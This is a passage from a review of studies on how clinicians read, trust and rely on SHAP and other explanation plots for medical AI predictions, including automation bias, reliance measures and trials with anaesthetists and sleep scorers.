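Six participants misread the counterfactual table more obviously, mistaking its three rows for a time series of the patient's values. This mistake would be even more likely with wearables, where clinicians expect readings over time. Once participants understood the table, some valued it for reasoning about what might lower the risk, while others found medical problems in it. One cardiologist said a suggested sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life", and warned that the table might prompt someone to raise haemoglobin with a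 transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

The anchor explanation confused four participants, fewer than either of the other explanations, but ten thought it too simple and ten ranked it last. Experienced cardiologists already knew that the two values mattered, and a range from 67% to 100% did not help them decide which patient to call first.

One of two requests about the SHAP chart came from a heart failure nurse, who wanted to see normal ranges. The chart lacks this information because SHAP compares a patient with the reference data, not with healthy people. More than half the records used to build the model came from patients who were decompensating, so a value could be better than average and get a blue bar but still be far from normal.

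Cardiologists also wanted trends. One said that for several laboratory values the course over time matters more than a single reading, and another said that a risk of 83% means little without knowing how fast it has risen. Time-aware plots, which were compared in another study of 206 clinicians, address this request. But the model discussed in these interviews learned from single laboratory tests. A trend line beside its bars would show useful information that the model had not used, and clinicians could easily assume that it had.

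### Features that clinicians do not know

Haas and colleagues recruited only people who routinely interpret the seven laboratory values. Interviews about cachexia show that clinicians have a harder task when they are unfamiliar with a model's features. Cachexia is a wasting syndrome that can be fatal and often accompanies lung cancer. A European group is developing a model to detect it early from scans that show both the body's structure and its sugar uptake. Interviewers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany a mock SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient. The features were measurements of organs, muscles and fat, such as the size of a hip muscle or the amount of fat around the torso.

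Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features, and five said they knew some of them. When the interviewers asked more, many turned out to know little more than the features' names. Only two, both specialists in nuclear medicine, said they could use the explanation to judge whether the model's result was valid. Ten said they could not, and one did not comment.

The study did not test anyone's judgement, so the two positive answers are self-assessments. But people rarely understate their competence in an interview about their own field, and the interviewers suspected that some had overstated it. The ten who could not use the explanation included the doctors who treat these patients and would have to explain the result to them. Several had also misunderstood what an explanation would be. One expected advice on nutrition, and another expected instructions for using the tool.

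Wearable models often use features that are even less familiar to clinicians. In the study of freezing of gait, one patient's top feature was how peaked the distribution of overall acceleration was. A neurologist knows what freezing looks like but has probably never seen a normal value for that number. The interviewees could at least name colleagues who knew how to read the scan measurements, but many sensor features fall outside every medical specialty, and the engineers who computed them may be the only people who know what they mean.

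### Ratings of usefulness

Some studies that seem to be about understanding instead measure how useful clinicians find the explanations. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, asked ten cardiologists and internists to review three patients and rate several explanations from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). The models predicted heart disease from clinical records, with features such as blood pressure and cholesterol, rather than from wearable data. The mean ratings were 4.5 for a SHAP plot of the whole patient group, 4.2 for counterfactual explanations and 3.1 for LIME, which one clinician found too technical for routine use. The clinicians also saw a waterfall plot for each patient, the study's only SHAP explanations of individual patients, but the paper gives no score for these plots.

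The group plot did best, which is odd because it is the same for all three patients and cannot explain why one of them has a high risk. The clinicians may have liked it because it confirmed that the model relies on familiar risk factors. That is a good reason to call the plot useful, but not evidence that they understood any particular prediction.

One example of the counterfactual explanations was that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce the risk by 15%. One clinician welcomed them, saying "I can tell the patient what to change". But changing one input to a model is different from giving a patient a cholesterol drug. Some of the heart specialists in Haas and colleagues' interviews noticed this kind of problem when the suggested values were absurd, but it is harder to notice when the value is plausible, as a reduction of 40 mg/dL is.

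### What the length of a bar means

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well people understood explanations of predictions from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates the risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, and the patients were fictitious.

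Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1, which changes one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone and measures how much the output changes. In the fall example, Occlusion-1 would give stride variability 0.40 and walking speed 0.30, compared with SHAP's 0.30 and 0.20. Each Occlusion-1 number is simple to interpret, but together they do not add up to the difference from the base value. For one patient in the study, a 65-year-old smoker with difficulty swallowing and a predicted risk of 31.9%, the percentages for the top six features added up to more than 100.

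Each participant saw SHAP charts and one version of Occlusion-1, either a chart or written sentences. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

In both groups the text scored reliably higher than the SHAP chart, but the difference between the two kinds of chart could have been due to chance. Format therefore seems to matter at least as much as the explanation method. The researchers did not test SHAP as text because they could not find a short wording that was accurate and clear. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added generated text to SHAP plots, and readers rated these easier to understand, though the gain was mostly among lay people. Participants with domain expertise rated text written for their context about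 the same as generic text.

Rago and colleagues then asked what a feature's percentage meant and offered four definitions. For Occlusion-1, the right answer was the change in risk when the feature goes to its baseline value. For SHAP, it was a representative importance relative to the baseline that accounts for different combinations of the other features. The portion of the risk that belongs to the feature was a wrong answer for both, though many people probably read such charts that way.

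Participants chose each definition from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A typical member of the public had about a 32% chance of choosing the right SHAP definition, and a typical medical student about 24%. Neither was reliably better than guessing. The text above each SHAP chart had described the percentages in almost the same words as the correct option. For Occlusion-1, the chance was about 24% for the public and 39% for the students, and only the students did better than guessing.

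In at least three of four cases, 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature, but they did not know what the bar lengths measured. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard, and the SHAP definition is vague enough that a sensible person might avoid it. Still, a clinician who reads a SHAP bar as an Occlusion-1 bar will misjudge how far the output would move without that feature.

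Even researchers who publish these plots can misread them. *Identification of Potential Biomarkers in Prostate Cancer Microarray Gene Expression* describes the red features in a force plot as having high values and the blue ones as having low values. Those are the meanings of the colours in a beeswarm plot, as *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* correctly explains in its study of children with sepsis. In a force plot, red means that the feature raises the model's output, whatever the feature's value. A model that predicts falls would probably give a slow walker a red arrow for walking speed, and a reader who confused the two colour codes would think she walked fast.

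*An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction* shows one patient's waterfall plot and concludes that age and blood pressure are "protective factors" for the predicted probability. A negative attribution for age means only that this patient's age lowered the output compared with the reference, perhaps because the patient was younger than average.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to test for. Before the main task in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, clinicians watched a short video about SHAP bar plots and then answered ten questions, some of which asked them to read an example plot. A similar check would have shown how many of the 15 heart specialists could read the chart they preferred.

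### Predicting a simulated AI

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested forward simulation with 200 people from the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree through an online platform and did not look for clinicians. The data were artificial curves, which look more like a wearable signal than laboratory values do, but the curves had no axis labels or medical meaning.

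Each curve wandered randomly up and down over 200 time points. The researchers added a peak to class A curves and a valley to class B curves, each 30 points wide and placed at random. The random part had its own peaks and valleys, so participants could not easily spot the added one. A coloured highlight marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. It did not show whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve under the highlight and work out the rule.

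There was actually no AI. The researchers fixed the answers themselves, which let them control exactly how faithful each highlight was as an explanation. In one group the highlight covered the added feature completely, and in the others it was shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it.

Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the answers for 20 more curves without feedback, where guessing would get half of them right. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI used:

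| Overlap between highlight and feature | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, people got about 11 of 20 right, barely better than chance. Reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result for 85% is uncertain, because the difference from 100% could be zero or more than two extra mistakes in 20. A moderate error in an explanation can therefore remove most of its value, at least when people have nothing else to go on.

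The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% correct highlights, nobody got more than 15 right. So even fully correct highlights did not guarantee understanding, although the participants were educated and the rule was simple. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighted areas and not the curve beneath them. A clinician could make a similar mistake with a force plot by noting which arrows are long without looking at the patient's values.

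People who could predict the AI could not always explain it. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct highlights, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as an overall trend, and two saw no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Even so, for nearly half of these people, testing only prediction would have led to a different conclusion than asking only for an explanation.

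Participants' self-ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their groups did little better than guessing. Averaged over the four groups, the correlation between any rating and accuracy was at most 0.24. With fully correct highlights it was 0.28 to 0.43, but this came mainly from the people who predicted well, and among the others it was close to zero. The ratings were thus least informative about the people who predicted poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about the 14 heart specialists' reports that the SHAP chart helped them.

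The experiment cannot show how well clinicians would perform with a real force plot. They would know what heart rate and walking speed are, which could help them or lead them to replace the model's rule with their own. Every group also saw a highlight, so it is unclear whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

### Plausible plots and wrong predictions

Clinicians often judge a plot by whether it fits what they know. Ten of the 15 heart specialists said the SHAP chart matched their own assessment of the patient. One cardiologist said they would have expected the top feature, NT-proBNP, which rises in the blood when the heart is under strain. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, and fit with clinical experience got one of the highest scores, 4.6 out of 5. Some researchers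 treat such agreement as support for the model. *Explainable AI uncovers novel EEG microstate candidate neurophysiological markers*, which identifies autism from electrical recordings of the brain, argues that the match between its plots and earlier findings "supports the biological plausibility" of the model's decisions.

Agreement with a plot shows that it contained what the reader expected. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treat this as a separate property of explanations, which they call information expectedness, and found it in 25 of the 82 studies. A cardiologist who expects NT-proBNP to come first will agree with any chart that puts it there, whether or not they know what the bar measures, and could do so after reading only the label on the longest bar.

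Agreement also doesn't show that the prediction is right. Suppose a wearable model reports that a patient is stressed, and the force plot has long red arrows for a fast heart rate and high skin conductance. Both are textbook signs of stress, the plot may be perfectly faithful, and a clinician could read every arrow correctly. But the patient has just hurried up four flights of stairs, so the model is wrong, and the plot looks the same as it would if the model were right. The face-video models that estimated heart rate had a similar problem, as their maps stayed faithful even when their errors more than quadrupled.

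A mismatch between the plot and physiology is more informative than a match, which is not a reason to accept the prediction. If the longest arrow belongs to a skin temperature of 21°C, the wearer has probably taken the device off, an error that would not be visible from the risk score alone. An implausible plot is therefore a reason to check the record. However, clinicians may also reject a correct prediction because the model has found a real sign that they were never taught to look for.

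Baer and colleagues could not study this problem because their simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation of it was also correct about the task. They propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, so that some participants see a faithful explanation of a mistaken AI. With clinicians and real sensor data, such an experiment could show whether people who say a plot makes sense can also tell when the model is wrong.

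## Whether the plots change trust and reliance

Researchers studying wearables often claim that attribution plots will build clinicians' trust. That trust helps a patient only if the clinician acts on the model's predictions and those predictions are right, so a survey of trust can't show on its own whether the plots help patients.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define reliance as how much a system influences a person. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm", and they measure reliance by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the model's advice.

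Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A nurse may distrust an alarm but follow it because ignoring it would be hard to justify. A cardiologist may trust a model and still overrule it for a patient she knows well.

When the decision is a number, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the model's estimate that the person moves:

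$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a cardiologist puts a patient's risk of hospital admission at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80%, and settles on 70%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had adopted the model's 80%. A negative value means that she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means that she moved past it.

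The formula gives odd results when the person's initial estimate is close to the model's. If the cardiologist begins at 79% and ends at 75%, her weight of advice is −4, which looks like a strong rejection of the model even though she changed her estimate by only four points. Researchers usually leave such cases out, so the measure describes only cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

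A weight of 0.75 also doesn't show what the plot contributed unless researchers compare it with the weight of advice in a prediction-only condition.

### When more reliance is better

Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 75% of her patients, and a plot persuades her to follow a model every time. Her accuracy would rise to 90% if the model is right for 90% of them, but fall to 55% if it is right for only 55%. The plot could be equally persuasive in both cases. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* makes the same point, citing an earlier review which argued that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

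Even a good model is sometimes wrong, so the ideal is to decide case by case. Appropriate reliance means relying on the model when it is better than oneself and not when it is worse. Nicolson and colleagues turned this into a rule for numerical estimates:

| | Clinician moved towards the model | Clinician did not move towards the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model was closer to the truth | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
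| Clinician's first estimate was at least as close | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The rule is based on the direction in which a clinician changes an estimate, not on the accuracy of the final estimate. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 26 weeks and the model estimates 36. The model is off by six weeks and she is off by four, so she should ignore it. If she moves to 30 weeks, she is exactly right, but the rule counts this as over-reliance.

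The rule also depends on the true answer, which nobody knows when making the decision. Someone who sensibly follows a model that is usually more accurate than they are will sometimes over-rely on it, so a perfect score is unrealistic.

### What clinicians say about their own trust

The strongest claims about trust come from surveys. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, describe a model that classifies single heartbeats. They designed it for wearable heart monitors but trained it on public recordings from 47 patients. For each beat, the system computes SHAP values, and a language model turns the largest into a short written report.

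Khalid and colleagues asked twelve practising cardiologists to read reports on normal and abnormal beats and rate five statements. Eleven agreed that the SHAP-based report increased their trust, and one was neutral. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers conclude that the result "directly addresses the 'black box' problem".

The survey cannot support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group. All 12 cardiologists saw the reports, so each had to guess how much they would have trusted the label alone. They also made no diagnoses, so the survey did not measure reliance. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the share who reported more trust, 61.5% to 99.8%, accounts for the small number of cardiologists but not for the missing comparison group.

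The examples were also easy. The reports resembled two printed in the paper, one for an abnormal beat with textbook signs and one for a plainly normal beat, and the model classified both correctly. On a different collection of recordings, the model's F1 score for abnormal beats fell from 0.928 to 0.861. The cardiologists saw no sign of that drop, so their trust could hardly have reflected it. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that they measured opinions of the explanations, not the explanations' effect on diagnosis. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* likewise warns against treating the high ratings from its five clinicians as evidence of clinical benefit.

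These surveys fit the pattern in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 31 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations in tools that support clinical decisions. SHAP was the most common method. Perceptions were mainly positive in 20 studies and neutral in 11, and no study reported a negative one. The studies had 3 to 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more.

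Clinicians have probably disliked some explanations. Researchers may be slow to publish a study in which clinicians rejected their tool, and the review included only papers from highly ranked journals and conferences. Clinicians who volunteer to try a new tool may also judge it more favorably than their colleagues would.

Clinicians' decisions also did not always improve or change when their opinions were positive. In the largest positive study, with 116 clinicians diagnosing melanoma, explanations raised confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. In a study of a model that predicts a dangerous heart rhythm, LIME explanations made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions.

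Researchers had reason to doubt such ratings before these surveys. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 prescribing experiment in which Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

### Adding an explanation to a prediction

Nicolson and colleagues included a prediction-only stage in their experiment. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant first judged 65 images without help, then did so again at least a day later with the model's estimate, a range about two weeks wide. In the final stage, at least a day after that, they also saw explanations.

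The explanations were image prototypes. The model compares parts of a scan with parts of scans from its training data, and the participants saw the best matches with the similar regions highlighted. A matching scan of a 30-week fetus would be a reason to think that the fetus being assessed is also about 30 weeks old. Unlike force plots, the prototypes didn't show how much each measurement contributed to the estimate, so the results are evidence about whether explanations in general build trust, but only indirect evidence about SHAP.

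| | No help | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Participant's estimate within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate cut the average error by about a third. The explanations added little. Between the last two columns, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant, and it may have come from practice, because everyone did the stages in the same order and was by then judging images for the third time.

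The experiment had ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The paper lists how much each person's error changed when the explanations were added, and those changes are compatible with anything from an average improvement of about 4.5 days to an average worsening of about 1.7 days.

The trust ratings don't support the expectation that explanations build trust. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, although both changes could be due to chance. Participants trusted the model too little. Its average error was 9.4 days, so participants who copied its predictions would have had an average error about five days lower than the group had with explanations. In the final stage, under-reliance was roughly twice as common as over-reliance.

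Participants also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages hide. With explanations, six became more accurate and four became less accurate. One participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This person wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations could change almost nothing for them.

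Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit from the explanations. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to have improved, with a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error. This result differs from that of the 2023 prescribing experiment, but it comes from ten people doing an unfamiliar task. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it, and none of the ten had trained to judge it by eye.

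*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that varied the amount of detail. Twenty-eight clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without help and then ten with each of four versions of a system that was 81% accurate. The simplest version gave only the model's label. The others added the probability of each class, then the location of the tumour, and finally separate outlines for high and low confidence in that location.

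| Version | Trust compared with label only (5-point scale) | Accuracy compared with label only |
|---|---|---|
| Label and probabilities | −0.05 | +0.5 points |
| Tumour location added | +0.06 | −7.3 points |
| Location with confidence levels | −0.15 | −6.8 points |

None of the differences in trust was statistically significant, but both drops in accuracy were. The clinicians also found the most detailed version harder to understand than the label alone, and spent longer on it. They may have been overloaded, as Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, or tired, since the two most detailed versions always came last. A probability or an outline describes the model's answer more than its reasons, so the study tested extra detail, not attributions.

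The clinicians' trust in a suggestion correlated strongly with how much they agreed with it (0.85), which makes trust ratings hard to interpret. A clinician may rate a suggestion as trustworthy because she had already reached the same diagnosis, in which case the model has not influenced her.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP itself in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* The task was to decide whether patients with COVID-19 should stay in hospital or go home, based on age, symptoms, blood tests, other illnesses and chest X-ray findings. None of the data came from wearables. Ten clinicians from the Italian hospital that had treated the patients took part, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases.

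Each clinician reviewed ten patients and saw three explanations for each. The first two, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree, explained the same opaque model. The third came from a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on one another and which people can in principle read directly. Clinicians rated SHAP highest for being easy to understand and for helping them make a proper decision.

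The researchers chose the patients so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong but not which. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions, and each agreed with at least 70%.

The ten clinicians made 100 judgements, 50 of them about wrong predictions. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. So clinicians who said the SHAP charts helped them decide accepted most of the model's mistakes. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked through their cases. Each agreed with nine predictions out of ten, and so accepted at least four of the five wrong ones. One of them spent longer studying the data of patients whose predictions were wrong, but still agreed with the model.

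Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The worry is reasonable, but the experiment can't show that the explanations caused it. There was no prediction-only condition, and the clinicians didn't record a decision before seeing the model's. They said whether they agreed only after viewing all three explanations, so the effect of SHAP can't be separated from that of the others. Every clinician also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have made them less careful with the later ones.

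Some of the predictions counted as wrong may also have been defensible. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Another doctor might reasonably have decided otherwise, and the clinicians' comments suggested that many of these patients were borderline cases. Agreeing with a debatable prediction is less worrying than agreeing with an obvious error. The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed to ask how difficult each case seemed to tell the two apart.

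Orłowska's thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, reports that clinicians found SHAP the least tiring of the three explanations to use. In the two think-aloud sessions, clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a decision tree. An easy chart is useful on a busy ward, but clinicians who read it quickly may also question it less. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the decision tree could encourage more critical thinking because it takes more effort, though their experiment did not test this.

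### Trust that comes from experience

Different explanation methods can rank the factors behind the same prediction differently, which might damage trust. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the interviewees a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each alert came with the three main factors according to two explanation methods.

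For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other method's three factors did not include it. For a second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These differences did not trouble most of the interviewees. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion.

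This attitude makes sense in intensive care, where a nurse can walk over and check the patient. There, the explanation is a hint about where to look first, and a poor hint wastes a few minutes. The consequences may be worse when a wearable raises the alert at a patient's home. A clinician who can't examine the patient may have little beyond the plot to help decide whether to phone, call the patient in or wait.

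The interviews also covered only correct alerts. Rahman and colleagues chose them to see whether clinicians would dismiss a good prediction because of a flawed explanation, and the clinicians mostly did not. But on a real ward, nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct. The interviews can't show whether two conflicting explanations would make clinicians suspicious of a false alarm, which would be useful, or whether they would ignore the conflict there too.

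The interviewees were less concerned about conflict between explanations than about conflict with their own judgement. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. They may therefore discount a model when it detects something they missed.

Eleven of the 14 said their trust would depend on repeated use and on seeing predictions turn out right. The heart specialists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed also expected to trust the tool only after training, consistent performance and experience with real patients, though they all thought explanations made it more valuable. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that clinicians in HIV care wanted to use a model alongside their own judgement for a while and compare the two. They also needed to know why it had flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether to act.

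Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at the start, when clinicians have no experience of the tool, and less as they learn how well it performs. This is a plausible prediction, but the interviews could not test it, because they lasted an hour at most and none of the interviewees had used an AI-based decision tool at work. A test would need to follow clinicians for months and measure their reliance, with and without plots, as they gain experience.

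Clinicians also need to find out whether predictions were right in order to learn from experience. An intensive care nurse usually knows within hours whether a patient has deteriorated. With wearables, clinicians may wait months to find out, or never find out. Suppose a model warns that an older woman is likely to fall, and her doctor arranges a walking frame and balance training. If she doesn't fall, the doctor cannot tell whether the help worked or she was never going to fall, and so learns little from the case about whether the model deserved to be trusted.

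## Whether clinicians decide better with the plots

Researchers can test whether a plot helps clinicians by giving them cases with known answers and comparing the decisions they make with and without the plot.

### Three conditions, with some wrong predictions

The comparison needs three conditions: clinicians working alone, clinicians who see the model's prediction, and clinicians who see the prediction with an explanation. The difference between the first two gives the value of the prediction, and the difference between the last two gives the value of the explanation.

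Some of the predictions also have to be wrong, and the results for those cases have to be reported separately. Suppose clinicians judge 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them:

| Condition | Correct decisions when the model is right (80 patients) | Correct decisions when the model is wrong (20 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Prediction only | 72 | 7 | 79 |
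| Prediction and plot | 76 | 3 | 79 |

The plot made clinicians follow the model more often. This corrected their decisions on four patients and led to wrong decisions on four others, so the total number of correct decisions did not change.

The total number of correct decisions also depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include. If the same clinicians behaved the same way with a model that was right for 95 patients out of 100, they would make about 87 correct decisions with the prediction alone and 91 with the plot. If the model was right for 50, they would make about 62 correct decisions with the prediction alone and 55 with the plot.

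The choice of patients for each condition also matters. A clinician who judges the same patient in all three conditions may remember the case. If each condition has a different set of patients, one set may be easier to judge. Researchers can avoid both problems by rotating the sets among clinicians, so that every set appears in every condition but no clinician sees a patient twice. The fetal-age study had all three conditions but did not rotate the sets.

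### Gains that could come from the prediction

The best-known early experiment had no condition in which clinicians saw predictions without plots. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (preprint 2017, journal version 2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues tested Prescience, the system that warns anaesthetists of low blood oxygen. They trained its model on data from 53,126 operations at two hospitals, including minute-by-minute readings from patient monitors, drugs, ventilator settings and medical history.

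The display showed the current odds of low oxygen relative to normal odds, and the main factors behind them. In one example, a normal pulse multiplied the odds by 0.75, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high BMI by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2, so the odds were about 2.4 times normal. These multipliers are equivalent to arrows in log-odds, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

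Five practising anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. In 198 cases they forecast, before surgery began, whether the patient's oxygen would drop at any point. In 523 others they forecast whether it would drop in the next five minutes. Each anaesthetist had help from Prescience for about half the cases, and the researchers divided the cases so that nobody judged one both with and without help. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC:

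| Forecast | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly improved the anaesthetists' forecasts, but they saw its prediction and explanation together, and the prediction alone could account for the whole gain. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation's coloured bars and copied the predicted number would have scored 0.83 before surgery, well above the group's 0.76. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when the anaesthetists departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

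The explanations may have persuaded sceptical doctors to move towards a good number, given them reasons to depart from it, or had no effect. The study would have needed a group that saw only the number to show which of these happened.

Lundberg and colleagues also estimated the system's potential effect nationwide. If American anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of drops in oxygen, they might anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more a year. The 15% is an assumption, and the doubling is based on five people watching replays in which low oxygen was common. They add that many of these events may be preventable, because about 20% of the risk prediction rests on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls, but that figure doesn't measure how many events a doctor could prevent.

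A later trial, Periop ORACLE, used a similar kind of display during live surgery. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan. Anaesthesia clinicians in a telemedicine unit at a St Louis hospital reviewed the records of patients who were in the operating theatre at the time. They rated each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

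A computer randomly assigned each review to be done with or without a machine-learning display. The display gave a probability for each complication and listed the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values. The latest versions of the models ranked held-out patients well, with an AUC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. Fritz and colleagues planned for 5,300 reviews, enough to detect a modest improvement in the clinicians' forecasts.

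*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that machine learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance, and recommends further work on the role of machine learning in real-time risk assessment.

Like the Prescience experiment, the trial compared unaided work with a complete display, so it can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the Shapley values. A failure is still easier to interpret than a gain, because neither part helped these clinicians much unless the Shapley values cancelled out a benefit from the probabilities, which seems unlikely.

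The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. The anaesthetists in the replays had little to do except forecast, and the events were frequent. In the telemedicine unit, clinicians reviewed real patients during a working day, and only about 2% of patients in the data used to test the model died. Much like a clinician who receives an alert from a wearable, they used data on a screen to judge patients they could not examine, so the disappointing telemedicine trial is probably the better guide for wearables.

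Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians. The kidney specialists among them assessed patients with end-stage disease, and the obstetricians assessed the risk of premature birth. AICare uses health records from repeated visits. It plots how a patient's risk has changed, lists the most influential features, compares the patient with others, and adds a recommendation written by a language model.

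Each clinician worked with AICare and in a baseline condition, in an order that varied between clinicians. With AICare, they reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, both statistically significant differences. Their accuracy was about the same in the two conditions.

Lower effort is a benefit if accuracy holds up, and a busy clinic might want the system for that alone. The rise in confidence is less welcome, because the clinicians became surer of their diagnoses without being right more often. With 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest rise or fall in accuracy.

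The averages don't show that senior and junior clinicians used the system differently. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and tended to take slightly longer, because they were looking for flaws in the model's reasoning. Junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used it to organise their own analysis. Zhu and colleagues can't tell which parts of AICare produced these effects, since everyone who used the system had all of them.

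### Opaque and transparent help with sleep recordings

The test closest to wearables, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), compared predictions from body-sensor recordings with and without explanations. The participants were eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years of experience. Sleep scorers read overnight recordings from sensors on the scalp, chest, abdomen, legs and elsewhere, and mark arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

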